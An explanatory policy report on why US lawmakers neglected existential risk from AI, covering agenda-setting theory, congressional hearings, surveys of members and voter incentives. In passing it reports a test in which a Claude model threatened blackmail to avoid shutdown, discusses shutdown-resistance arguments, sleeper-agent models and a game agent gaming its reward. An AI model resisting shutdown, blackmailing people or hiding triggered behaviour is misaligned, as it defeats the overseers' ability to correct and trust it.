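# Why US policymakers have paid little attention to existential risk from AI, and what stands in the way of action

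## What is existential risk from AI, and what does it mean for it to be on the policy agenda?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the risk that advanced AI could cause human extinction or permanently and drastically reduce humanity's prospects. The idea is much older than today's systems. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine smarter than people could design even better machines and leave human intelligence far behind, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom published a book about the risk, *Superintelligence*, in 2014. It became a public issue in 2023, when leading AI researchers and the heads of the largest AI companies signed a warning that AI might end human life. The US Congress has passed no law aimed at this risk, and its members seldom discussed it before attention surged in September 2026.

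Whether this record is a mistake or sound judgement depends largely on how likely the danger is, and informed people disagree widely about that. Either way, an explanation has to cover both why officials talked about the subject so little and why talking about it has not yet produced a law.

### Existential, catastrophic and present harms

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) found that critics and believers alike treat "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" as synonyms. The paper proposes keeping "existential" for extinction, since that is what most of the argument is about. The philosopher Toby Ord uses the word more broadly, to include a collapse of civilisation from which people never recover or a dystopia they can never leave. The broader sense matters for AI because it covers a future in which people survive but have permanently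 lost control of their affairs to machines.

A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large harm, such as mass deaths, that need not threaten humanity's survival. For example, an engineered pathogen that killed fifty million people would be a catastrophe, but humanity would survive it. Legislators often write about this wider class of risks. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) quotes a framework from Senators Romney, Reed, Moran and King, who feared that AI would help terrorists or foreign adversaries develop biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear weapons. A law to prevent this could also lower existential risk, since the worst such weapons might threaten everyone, but it might do nothing about an AI system that escapes its developer's control.

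Fraud, biased decisions and lost jobs are different again. They happen now, to people who can complain to their representatives. Some critics, among them the AI researcher Timnit Gebru, say that talk of extinction draws attention away from such harms and suits the companies that cause them. Swoboda and colleagues reconstructed this argument premise by premise and found its causal links unproven. Funding for generative AI did rise nearly eightfold in a year, for example, but the success of ChatGPT explains that more simply than fear of extinction does. (One of the authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which in 2023 called for a pause in the largest AI experiments.)

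A more modest version of the complaint doesn't depend on that causal claim. Officials have limited time, and focusing on a remote danger leaves them less of it for near ones. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025), a commentary from the Washington think tank, argues that misaligned AI is a real problem but that more urgent harms should come first. Part of its case was that AI agents were nowhere near doing AI research. That part is out of date, since agents now do a growing share of the research at the leading laboratories, but the point about limited time still holds.

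### Why some researchers expect loss of control, and others doubt it

AI could threaten survival through misuse, as with the weapons above, or through loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or shut down an AI system that acts against their wishes. The argument for expecting loss of control starts from the premise that developers cannot state exactly what they want, so a system may follow the letter of its instructions and miss the purpose. For example, an agent that researchers trained to collect points in a racing game went round in circles collecting points and never tried to win. Staying switched on and gathering resources will usually help a system achieve its final goal, whatever that goal is, so systems with different goals would all have a reason to resist shutdown, which philosophers call instrumental convergence. If developers reach artificial general intelligence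 (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, and it goes on to improve its own design, the result could be superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at nearly all such tasks. By the time anyone noticed that a superintelligent system had the wrong goals, it could foresee and defeat attempts to correct it.

Doubters dispute different steps in the argument for existential risk. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread gradually and stay under human control, as electricity did. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, grants that power would be useful for many goals, but says the argument also requires that AI systems would pursue it even if that meant permanently disempowering humanity. Money is useful for most people's goals, but few people rob banks, because they also care about other things. Thorstad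 adds that language models understand human values rather well. For example, when GPT-4o was asked to give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave the right reasons.

That last point is weak evidence about how a model will behave, because a model can answer an ethical question correctly and still act badly when it has a task to finish. In tests that Anthropic reported in 2025, one of its Claude models sometimes threatened to reveal a man's affair if he shut it down. Still, blackmailing one person is far from disempowering humanity, and Thorstad complains that nobody has shown how such behavior would scale up to that.

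The best-known expression of the concern is the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which calls for "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the chief executives Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Professors from Chinese universities, Bill Gates, and Ted Lieu, a member of the US House of Representatives, also signed. Meta's leaders had not signed when the Center published the statement on 30 May 2023, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The statement gives no estimate of how likely extinction is and does not propose what a government should do. The Center wanted it to open up discussion.

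### How a subject reaches government

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon distinguished the subjects that officials are discussing and taking seriously from the shorter list that is up for a vote or a binding decision. He called the first list the governmental agenda, though "discussion agenda" is plainer, and the second the decision agenda. When Senators Schumer, Rounds, Heinrich and Young encouraged committees in 2024 to define AGI better and to work out how likely and how dangerous it was, they were putting AGI on the discussion agenda without requiring anyone to vote.

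Kingdon described three streams that run through government more or less independently. The problem stream consists of conditions that officials have come to see as theirs to fix, which they notice through statistics, failings in existing programmes, or disasters. The policy stream consists of proposals, which specialists refine over years and which survive if they look workable and affordable. The politics stream consists of the national mood, pressure from interest groups, elections and changes of personnel. Problems and politics shape the discussion agenda, while the decision agenda depends on all three streams coming together, according to *Understanding the conditions that influence the roles of midwives in Ontario* (Mattison, Lavis and colleagues, 2020), which applies Kingdon's scheme to Canadian health care.

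They rarely stay together long. Kingdon called the opportunity a policy window, and the people who exploit it policy entrepreneurs, who put time, energy and money into attaching a favoured solution to the problem of the moment. The framework is a metaphor, and DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, acknowledge complaints that scholars have applied it without much rigour. It is better for finding where an issue is stalled than for predicting when it will advance. Signé (2026), in *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*, describes a later version by Nicole Herweg and colleagues, with two windows, that is more useful for stalled issues. The first window produces a proposal. In the second, politicians have to adopt it, and vetoes, party discipline and the number of seats each side holds matter much more.

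In 1993, Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones sought to explain why policy on most subjects hardly changes for years and then changes suddenly. They argued that officials cannot consider everything at once, so they leave most subjects to whoever already handles them. Often that is a "policy monopoly", a settled group that controls both how people define the issue and who gets access to the institutions that decide it. When outsiders break that control, attention jumps and policy can change a great deal in a short time. On this account, years of silence about a risk are normal and are weak evidence of how large the risk is.

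Public attention to AI does not carry over evenly to officials, either. Signé reports a 2024 study by Daniel Schiff that compared social-media discussion of AI with the attention policymakers gave it. Policymakers followed the public's lead on AI's economic side but not on its ethics. Extinction doesn't fit exactly under either subject, but the finding is a reason not to assume that public worry about it will make Congress worry too.

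Some bursts of attention start with a focusing event, a visible event that draws officials' notice to a problem. Birkland (1997), in *After Disaster*, made Kingdon's loose term measurable by defining it as an event that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals the possibility of future harm, concentrates that harm on a particular place or community, and becomes known to officials and the public at virtually the same time. Extinction could not be a focusing event, because no one would be left to respond. A near miss could be one, since revealing a possible future harm is enough, but a gradual accumulation of worrying test results would fit the definition poorly. DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *During Disaster*, concluded that even COVID-19 didn't meet the definition, because it came on gradually, experts had expected something like it, and it struck everywhere. They also stress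 that attention often doesn't lead to policy change. School shootings, for example, reliably get onto the agenda in the United States but seldom change the law.

### Who would have to act

A bill in Congress starts in committee. Committees hold hearings, rewrite bills and choose which to send on, and a bill that falls under several committees may have to satisfy each of them. Party leaders control time on the floor, so the Speaker of the House or the Senate majority leader can stop a bill by not scheduling a vote on it. In the Senate, most bills also need sixty votes to end debate. Both chambers must then pass identical text. If they haven't done so by the end of the two-year Congress, the bill dies and its sponsors have to start again. The president signs or vetoes the bills that pass, and can also direct federal agencies by executive order, within the powers those agencies already have.

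The Commerce Department is the agency closest to the subject. Its AI testing centre, originally the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. The centre's staff evaluate AI models, but Congress has given them no power to block a release.

States can legislate too, and California and New York have passed laws on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A federal law can override state laws on the same subject, which is called preemption. Congress can preempt state law entirely, or set a national minimum and let states go further. This choice can matter more than anything else in a bill, because federal rules that are weaker than the state rules they replace leave the subject less regulated than before.

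### An example: fifteen years of oil-spill bills

American oil-spill law went through all of these stages. In *Oil Spill Compensation and Liability Legislation*, Congressman Walter B. Jones (1989), who chaired the House committee where the bills began, gave an exasperated account of their first fourteen years. Spills in the late 1960s, including a televised one off Santa Barbara, had put the subject on the discussion agenda, and a 1970 law made spillers liable for some cleanup costs. In 1975 the committee held its first hearings on a more comprehensive scheme, with strict liability for the oil industry and an industry-financed fund to compensate victims. Officials therefore recognised the problem and had a worked-out proposal to address it. The House passed versions in five Congresses, including by 322 votes to 59 in 1977 and by 288 to 11 in 1980.

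None of these bills became law. In 1978 the Senate passed its own bill ten days before the session ended, too late to reconcile it with the House's. In 1980 toxic waste at Love Canal, in New York State, shifted Congress's attention to hazardous chemicals. Negotiators dropped the oil provisions from the resulting Superfund law after Senate leaders promised to move them quickly in the next Congress, but those leaders then lost their majority in an election. The Reagan administration opposed the bill until 1984. According to Jones, the main obstacle throughout was preemption. The House wanted a single national system to replace the states' own funds and liability laws, and the two chambers could not agree on it. In 1986 the House gave way on state funds, but negotiators still removed most of the oil provisions.

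Tankers kept spilling oil in the meantime. The *Argo Merchant* leaked about 8.5 million gallons off Nantucket in the winter of 1976–77, and the *Amoco Cadiz* lost 68 million off Brittany in 1978. On 24 March 1989, eight days after Jones had reintroduced the bill, the *Exxon Valdez* spilled almost 11 million gallons into Alaskan waters. According to *30 Years Ago*, a chronology from NOAA, the federal ocean agency, the House passed the bill 375 to 5 that November, and several more spills occurred while the chambers negotiated. The final votes were unanimous, and President George H. W. Bush signed the Oil Pollution Act on 18 August 1990. Whether the act would preempt state laws was one of the last points that Congress settled, a former committee counsel told Mulkern (2010) in *How Long to Pass an Oil Spill Bill?*, and the final version left those laws in place.

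The *Argo Merchant* had leaked nearly as much oil, so size alone cannot explain why only the Alaska spill produced a law. People Mulkern interviewed pointed to the pictures from Alaska, a president who wanted environmental credentials for re-election, and the lack of a 1989 election to cut the work short. A bill was also ready after years of revision. Birkland compares the case with the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The accident's effects were intangible, the politics of nuclear power were already polarised, and the results were much less concrete.

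## How much attention did Congress pay to the risk before September 2026?

Some members of Congress talked about existential risk from AI from 2023 onwards, but they were few and seldom held a meeting specifically about it. Nobody seems to have published a count of how often members mentioned extinction or loss of control. The evidence is a handful of documents and transcripts, one academic study of Senate hearings, and an AI model's survey of members' statements.

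### The doomsday forum and the roadmap

In the autumn of 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Democratic majority leader of the Senate, and three colleagues held nine AI Insight Forums, at which more than 150 experts discussed AI with senators. Most covered subjects such as jobs, elections, privacy and copyright. The eighth, on 6 December, was titled "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". (Alignment means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people want them to.) Schumer (2023), in *Senator Schumer Opening Statement*, set aside one hour for the long-term risks and one for possible solutions. He wanted to hear whether AI could help someone make a deadly new pathogen, how many breakthroughs it would take to get from ChatGPT to superintelligence, and whether other countries would hold back if the United States did.

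Schumer opened a 2023 Senate AI forum by asking everyone for their "p(doom)", the probability they gave to AGI turning out disastrously for humanity. Answers varied widely and some people declined to give one, a participant told Axios (*What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year*, 2023). Schumer wouldn't tell reporters his own.

The written statements disagreed just as much. *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum* (2023) argued that people should expect to lose control of the future to very capable AI. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a non-profit that has long warned of this. The computer scientist Andrew Ng complained of "vastly overhyped fears of catastrophe" in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023). Schumer said afterwards that some participants had been less alarmed than he expected.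 Even so, one of the four conclusions in *Senator Schumer Closing Statement* (2023) was that alignment research is key to reducing existential risk and that the federal government should help advance it.

Little of this reached the roadmap that the four senators published in May 2024 as the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group. Its nineteen pages of policy text mention "doomsday scenarios" once, in the introduction, and never use the words "extinction" or "existential". The list of forums renames the eighth "Safeguarding Against AI Risks". In the chapter of that name, which takes up less than two pages, the senators ask committees to work out, among other things, when the government should require tests of a model before its release. They also ask committees to define AGI and assess its dangers, but only in a single paragraph of the national security chapter.

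Catastrophic risk gets roughly two of the roadmap's nineteen pages, even counting the whole risk chapter, the AGI paragraph and the scattered passages on biological and other weapons. The chapter on supporting innovation gets more than four, and opens with a call for at least $32 billion a year in non-defence spending. In June 2024 Roll Call's *Downplaying AI's existential risks is a fatal error, some say* reported that the roadmap had "largely sidestepped" the threat to humanity.

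### A licensing plan, and the bills that died

The most demanding proposal of 2023 came from Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, who led the Senate Judiciary subcommittee on technology. In September, they announced a framework that would have required companies developing sophisticated AI models, or models for high-risk uses, to register with an independent oversight body, according to the law firm Akin's *Sens. Richard Bluementhal (D-CT) and Josh Hawley (R-MO) Unveil Bipartisan AI Framework* (2023). That body could have audited the models and issued or refused licences. This bears directly on existential risk, because a regulator that can refuse a licence can stop a dangerous model. The rest of the framework covered liability for harms, competition with other countries, transparency, and protection for consumers and children, according to a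 summary by CSET, a Georgetown University think tank.

The legal blog Inside Privacy (2023) reported that Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal by the end of 2023. By June 2024, according to Roll Call, Congress had not fast-tracked any of the plans for supervising advanced AI. Mitt Romney, who with three other senators had proposed safeguards for only the largest models, did not expect a law that year. "We move as slow as molasses," he said, particularly in an election year.

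More than 100 AI bills died when the 118th Congress ended in January 2025. That total is a poor measure of how Congress treated existential risk, because it includes bills on every use of AI. Totals were also large before ChatGPT was released. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) counted 173 pieces of legislation in 2019 and 2020 that focused on AI or contained language about it. The laws that passed are more informative. A tracker from the law firm Steptoe (2026), which follows selected AI topics, listed one enacted statute as of August 2026, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025, which deals with sexual images, including deepfakes, posted without the subject's consent.

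### A survey of what members have said

The nearest thing to a census of members' views is *What Washington Says About AGI*, posted on the web forum LessWrong on 16 January 2026. It used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to search the web for every member's public statements on AI, at a cost of a few hundred dollars. OpenAI's GPT-4o then scored each member on how seriously they took AGI, how much they worried about existential risk, and how far rivalry with China drove their position. To score high on existential risk, a member had to see AI as a danger to humanity and not just to the United States. On the China scale, 0 meant that the member didn't mention China or thought it irrelevant, and 100 meant that rivalry with China was the only motive they gave.

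Roughly 20 members took AGI seriously. For 151 others, more than a quarter of Congress, Claude could not find any substantial quotes about AI.

The post labels eleven of the 21 members in the first group as worried about safety, three as partly worried about it, and seven as thinking mainly about losing to China. The eleven are eight Democrats, the independent Bernie Sanders, and two Republicans, Hawley and Nathaniel Moran of Texas. Elissa Slotkin of Michigan is the only Democrat among the seven. The safety label covers AI safety in general, so some of the eleven may not have spoken of extinction, and the label for Jill Tokuda of Hawaii rests on very few statements. But some have been blunt, including Ted Lieu of California, who has a computer science degree and has said that AI could "destroy the world, literally".

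The numbers are rough, and the author admits that scores from a language model are noisy, though the quotations had very few errors when checked against the original sources. The list is also incomplete. It omits Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, although he had told a House hearing seven months earlier that the first country to reach superintelligence would probably dominate the century. A careful recount might well find thirty members instead of twenty, but two hundred would be surprising.

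### The China committee's hearing of June 2025

Torres was speaking at a hearing on 25 June 2025. The newsletter Transformer, in *Washington is waking up to AGI*, welcomed the hearing as a sign of awareness that would have been unthinkable a few months before. The committee studies competition with the Chinese Communist Party, and the hearing's full title was "Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead".

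Two of the three witnesses brought up loss of control themselves. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who handles government affairs for the AI Policy Network, told members that the United States was in two races, one with China for commercial and military advantage and another towards superintelligence, which he described as "humanity against time". He asked Congress for a classified programme to measure the risk of losing control. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described the company's blackmail test.

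Fourteen members spoke, according to the transcript, the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), and four of them raised loss of control:

- Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, played a clip from *The Matrix* of humans fighting a rogue AI army. He said that no AI, American or Chinese, should come out until people know it is safe, and announced a bill to require that AGI be aligned with human values.
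- Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked whether he should be worried about the blackmail test. Clark told him not to be, because American companies publish such research. Dunn then asked whether a Chinese model could behave one way for six months and another way afterwards. Clark said that it could, and that such "sleeper agents" are very hard to detect. "I am not sure I feel a lot better," Dunn replied.
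- Tokuda asked whether a state that lost control of its own AI could create an independent actor that the whole world would have to contend with. Her time had run out, so she requested the answer in writing.
- Moran pointed out that AI would soon be able to do its own research and might solve problems in ways people can't control. What he asked, however, was how the United States could harness this while keeping it from China.

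The other ten mostly had different worries. John Moolenaar, the chairman, asked about chip smuggling, and others asked about propaganda, stolen technology, Chinese battle planning, state laws, power supply and jobs. Seth Moulton wanted something like a Geneva convention to limit what adversaries do with AI in war. Ro Khanna asked whether outside checks should be mandatory for high-risk AI, and Clark thought it was too early to say. Dusty Johnson said the testimony had probably "scared the hell out of" many members, then asked whether too much attention to safety would make America lose the race.

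Four out of fourteen is a far higher share than the survey found in Congress as a whole. But two of the three witnesses had raised the subject that morning, and the hearing was unusual for an AI hearing. Congress held many others, including four in one week of September 2025, one of them on preemption, according to Akin's *AI Hearings* (2025). In March 2026 a Senate Commerce subcommittee titled its hearing on AI safety "Less Hype, More Help", according to the news site Legis1's *Senate Commerce Panel Pitches AI as Economic Engine, Not Existential Threat* (2026).

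### Two signs of concern in spring 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company restricted who could use it. Nine days later a House Oversight subcommittee held a roundtable on "Artificial Intelligence and American Power". *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), a news report that Representative Dave Min's office reposted, describes what eight members raised. James Walkinshaw worried that federal workers were putting sensitive data into chatbots. William Timmons asked about fake pornography, and Yassamin Ansari about the war with Iran and the energy that AI uses. John McGuire worried that a model with moral scruples might stop American forces from using lethal force, an unusual version of the concern about losing control of AI. Eric Burlison compared one company's factory automation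 to *Star Trek*. Min feared a revolution if Congress didn't prepare for AI's effects on members' constituents.

Only Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked about extinction or something close to it. He wanted to know whether any panelist believed that in the AI race "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, founder of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, said he didn't think AI would kill us but that the government should seriously fund safety research. Maxwell Frost, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, worried more about Congress than about the technology. He had no faith that Congress would put basic protections in place, and compared the situation he imagined ten years later to a house on fire.

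On 13 May, 35 House members from both parties wrote to the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, about Mythos. Their letter, published by the office of Rep. Latta (2026), is mainly about computer security. The signers wanted a plan for handling the many software flaws that AI was finding, and early access to the models for people who defend important systems. They also asked the government to watch for sudden jumps in AI's ability to do AI research or to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They warned that a model able to help build its successor could leave the government much less time to respond. They listed emergencies to plan for, such as the theft of a model or the release of a powerful one without safeguards, but the letter does not mention extinction or developers losing control of a model.

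Five of the signers, Lieu, Moran, Krishnamoorthi, Bill Foster and Donald Beyer, are among the eleven members whom the LessWrong survey labelled as worried about safety, so the omission doesn't show that the signers were unconcerned. Thirty-five people can agree more easily on software flaws than on existential risk, and Cairncross's office deals with software flaws. The next day Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican writing alone, went further in a letter to the administration, published by the office of Sen. Banks (2026), which listed "loss of control to AI systems themselves" among the dangers that the government should be able to assess. In June he asked officials to take into account AI that improves itself without human help, Bloomberg Government reported in *AI Oversight Should Keep Up With Latest Models, GOP Senator Says* (2026).

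### What the counts miss

The closest thing to a systematic study of hearings is Rachel Leach's *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026). It covers the six "Oversight of AI" hearings that the Blumenthal–Hawley subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, about fifteen hours of testimony. Leach sorted the witnesses by affiliation and coded passages of a few lines each by theme. Most of the witnesses came from industry (ten of sixteen by one of her counts, though elsewhere she gives the total as 21). She found that senators took up three ideas from industry witnesses: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies must build it so that American values prevail. She doesn't report how often each idea came up, and she had no category for extinction.

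Counting uses of the phrase "existential risk" would also be an imperfect measure of attention. In 2023 Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, opened her party's side of a House science hearing by listing AI's risks, and remarked that some people "have even posited existential risks", according to the transcript at Tech Policy Press. A search for the phrase would find that passing remark but miss Crane's question about destruction.

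Counts of public statements also miss much of what Congress does. Before the forums, Schumer's group arranged three AI briefings for senators, the last a classified one for the whole Senate. Staff draft questions and bills for months before a member says anything, and some offices have had help from AI fellows paid by outside donors. The campaign group ControlAI has privately briefed lawmakers' offices on extinction risk. This suggests that concern was wider than the public record shows. But public statements can also overstate concern. A reader with experience of policy work commented under the LessWrong survey that a member can say they are worried about a problem and then vote against every bill that addresses it.

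### Was extinction getting too much attention?

In 2023 many people made the opposite complaint, that Washington was preoccupied with extinction. The complaint had some basis. Amodei, Bengio and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell were the only witnesses at the second hearing Leach studied, and each had signed a public warning about advanced AI. Blumenthal said there that superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away. Wasil and Durgin wrote in 2024 that many US policymakers recognised the potential for extreme risks, but their evidence is a collection of quotations, which can't show how common the view was. As late as 2026 Thorstad called the level of international concern "unprecedented" and said that the arguments for existential risk were too weak to justify it. His examples are a British summit, more than $600 million in funding for the Future of Life Institute, and a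 California bill, none of which comes from Congress.

If extinction is as unlikely as Ng and Thorstad believe, even a two-hour forum may have been more attention than it deserved. The evidence from Congress is against the complaint that attention to extinction crowded out present harms. Two of the six hearings Leach studied were about journalism and election deepfakes, and most of the Insight Forums dealt with existing problems. Leach does think that senators neglected present harms, but she blames the promise of future benefits. Although Altman had told them that OpenAI's systems couldn't yet help to cure cancer or fix the climate, Blumenthal was soon describing both as "enormously productive uses".

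## Why might elected officials neglect a catastrophe they believe is possible?

A member of Congress who believes that AI might kill everyone still has to choose which problems to work on now. Political scientists have long argued that elected officials do too little to prevent disasters, even ones they expect, because prevention places immediate burdens on people who will complain, while those who benefit later may never notice. The best evidence for this argument, which predates concern about AI, comes from floods and hurricanes.

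### Who pays and who benefits

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that groups often fail to pursue a shared interest because people who will benefit whether or not they help have a reason to leave the work to others. Small groups in which every member has a lot at stake organise much more easily. The political scientist James Q. Wilson applied this idea to regulation in the 1970s. He argued that rules that impose heavy costs on one industry for a small benefit to everybody are hard to pass, because the industry fights them and most of the people who would gain aren't following the issue.

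Preventing extinction would benefit everyone, but the costs of regulating frontier models would fall mainly on a few developers and their investors and suppliers, who have billions of dollars at stake.

Wilson thought such laws could pass when somebody stirs up public feeling and puts the industry on the defensive, as Ralph Nader did for car safety in 1966. He called this "entrepreneurial" politics. Olson's logic also allows for a few rich donors who care enough to pay for the organising themselves, and the AI safety movement has had some. So the theory predicts only that these laws will be difficult to pass.

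Most of the people who would benefit from efforts to prevent an existential catastrophe can't vote in American elections. About 96% of people alive today live in other countries, and future generations can't vote at all, though philosophers such as Bostrom and Ord regard their loss as much of what makes extinction so bad. Other countries also complicate decisions about spending and regulation. In *Existential AI risk*, a comment on Charles Jones's estimate of how much society should spend on the danger, the economist Chevalier (2025) points out that if rich countries pay for alignment research, others can benefit for free. If the United States instead holds back its own developers, other countries may take more risks to get ahead, which would undo some of the benefit.

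Short electoral terms explain the neglect of AI risk less well than the neglect of problems like climate change, whose worst effects will come after today's politicians have left office. Many people who fear superintelligence expect it within years, so the disaster could happen during a senator's six-year term and kill everyone, including the senator. If members of Congress believed that, short terms alone wouldn't explain why they did so little.

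### What voters reward

A better explanation may be that voters give politicians no credit for prevention. Healy and Malhotra's *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009) compared county results in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with federal spending in each county over the three years before each election. It separated relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood defences and earthquake planning. It controlled for lasting differences between counties, national conditions in each election year, disaster damage, and each county's vote in the previous election.

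When disaster relief spending rose from $1 to $10 per person in a county, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points of the vote there. On average, it took about $27,000 of relief to win one extra vote. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes.

Yet disaster preparedness was a better investment than relief. Healy and Malhotra estimated that spending 1% more on preparedness reduced later damage by about 0.1%. Damage averaged $47 billion over the three years before each of the 1996, 2000 and 2004 elections, so an extra $6.7 million of preparedness saved about $49 million, or roughly $7 for each dollar spent. They estimated that the saving over the whole life of the projects was about $15 for each dollar. Between 1985 and 2004, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

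Voters rewarded disaster relief paid directly to individuals, but not relief spent on shared needs, such as clearing debris, or spending on preparedness. Despite the study's title, ordinary short-sightedness doesn't seem to explain why they ignored preparedness. Spending in the year before an election had about the same effect as spending over three years, and voters ignored even the projects that began and ended within one presidential term. This is discouraging for AI safety, because a government can shorten a project but can't provide protection from extinction to individuals separately.

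There are exceptions. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 the government invested heavily in airport security, which passengers can see. After Hurricane Katrina, 64% of California's voters approved $4.1 billion of borrowing for flood control, including majorities in counties that would gain little from it directly. The mood didn't last in New Orleans itself. In late 2006, 30% of residents put repairing the levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008 only 2% of voters there named hurricane protection as their top concern. (The two questions were slightly different, but the fall is too large for that to explain.)

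Project Impact, a programme run by the federal disaster agency FEMA, suggests that politicians can sometimes earn credit for prevention by making it visible. In the late 1990s it gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million and worked with local businesses and leaders to prepare for disasters. Between 1996 and 2000 the Democrats, who held the White House, did 1.9 points better in the counties involved than elsewhere, though Healy and Malhotra couldn't rule out other causes.

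These findings concern presidents and public spending. When Healy and Malhotra repeated the analysis for Senate elections, the estimated effects of preparedness spending were near zero but too imprecise to support a firm conclusion. A vote to regulate an industry also differs from spending on preparedness, because voters might see it as standing up to powerful companies. The study is good evidence that successful prevention can go unrewarded, but weaker evidence of how voters would treat a member of Congress who backed an AI bill.

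### An illustrative bill

An invented example shows how weak the incentive could be. Suppose there is a 1% chance that AI will kill everyone in the next ten years, spread evenly over the decade, and that a bill would cut this chance to 0.9%. The United States has about 340 million people, so a cut of 0.1 percentage points would save 340,000 American lives in expectation, or nearly 800 in the average House district, a benefit that few bills match.

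A House member faces the voters in two years. The risk over those two years is about 0.2%, and the bill removes a tenth of it, so it has about one chance in 5,000 of preventing extinction before the next election. Even if it did, voters wouldn't know it had saved them. If the bill failed and the catastrophe came, nobody would be left to punish the member for voting against it. Voters could see what the bill had done for them only if there were a near miss.

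Voters could see the harm from an AI safety bill much sooner than the benefits. If a developer cancelled a data centre in a member's district and blamed the bill, the member's opponent could tell voters how many jobs had been lost.

The member also has a personal interest in survival, but it gives him little reason to support the bill. A sixty-year-old American man already has more than a one in ten chance of dying within ten years, so a cut of 0.1 percentage points hardly changes his prospects, and his one vote will seldom decide whether the bill passes. A member who supports the bill is probably acting on conviction. Plenty of members do that, but they have many other causes to choose from.

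### Risks that nobody has lived through

People learn from disasters that recur. After enough floods, towns build levees and stop building on the flood plain. Wiener (2016), a law professor, argues in *The tragedy of the uncommons* that rare catastrophes don't allow this. The title plays on the tragedy of the commons, in which many users each have a reason to take too much from a shared resource, such as a fishery. Societies can overcome that problem by learning from experience to act together, but they can't learn from a catastrophe that has never happened, and if it is bad enough they won't be able to use the lesson afterward.

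Wiener gives two psychological reasons for the neglect. The first is what he calls the "unavailability heuristic". People judge how likely something is partly by how easily they can think of an example, so a danger without examples seems unlikely. The second is that people grow numb as the number of victims rises, so eight billion deaths don't feel a thousand times worse than eight million. Wiener also describes a legal problem, which he calls "underdeterrence". The threat of a lawsuit makes a company careful only if both the company and the courts would still exist after the catastrophe.

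AI only partly fits this account. Nobody has lived through a large-scale loss of control, but many people have seen one in films, and members of Congress have brought up *The Matrix* and *Star Trek* when discussing AI. Films make the danger easy to imagine, though they may also make it easier to dismiss as fiction. Wiener also expects experts to worry more than the public about risks nobody has experienced, the reverse of the usual pattern for dangers people have experienced. But experts disagree about the risk from AI, so it isn't clear whose level of concern the public should match.

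Wiener's case for acting early rests more on this inability to learn than on uncertainty. Governments handle many uncertain risks by waiting to see what happens and then correcting course, which is reasonable as long as the first mistake isn't fatal. But he also warns that precautions can set the wrong priorities or increase some other catastrophic risk. For example, slowing AI down might delay a defence against an engineered pandemic.

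### Contradictory advice and little feedback

Even a member of Congress who wanted to act would have trouble finding out what to do. In *Import AI 410*, published two months before he testified to the China committee, Anthropic co-founder Clark (2025) imagines a day in the life of a senior policymaker. At breakfast, the policymaker worries about a war in Europe and rising prices. Later, an earnest young person with a PhD explains that something like a god will arrive in two years and that everyone will die unless the government deals with it now. Clark thinks people who talk this way often don't realise how crazy they sound.

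Learning about AI risk takes time from staff who are already working on constituents' medical problems or on jobs. Experts also disagree. Some say AI is mostly hype, others that it is very important and the government should leave it alone, and others that it will probably kill everyone. Each group believes the others started from the wrong assumptions. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), a guide to AI and global risks, describes three camps with different views of where AI is heading. An official without technical training can't settle the argument but can find a respectable expert to support whichever vote is most convenient.

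Each possible policy also has a price, according to Clark:

- Export controls on chips cost a large industry money and add to tension with other countries.
- An institute to study AI needs staff taken from other work, or money that other deserving groups wanted.
- Voluntary commitments require negotiation with companies that have more people on the job and better information. If the talks succeed, critics accuse the official of having been captured by the industry.
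- A law uses up political favours. Companies fight it or try to bend it to their advantage, and opponents pick over its effects for years.

Suppose the official carries out all four policies. The reward is having averted or delayed a catastrophe that most people had never heard of and most of the rest did not believe in. It is very hard to know whether the policies helped. The young person with the PhD thanks the official, but says that the policies were the minimum and that the danger has grown since.

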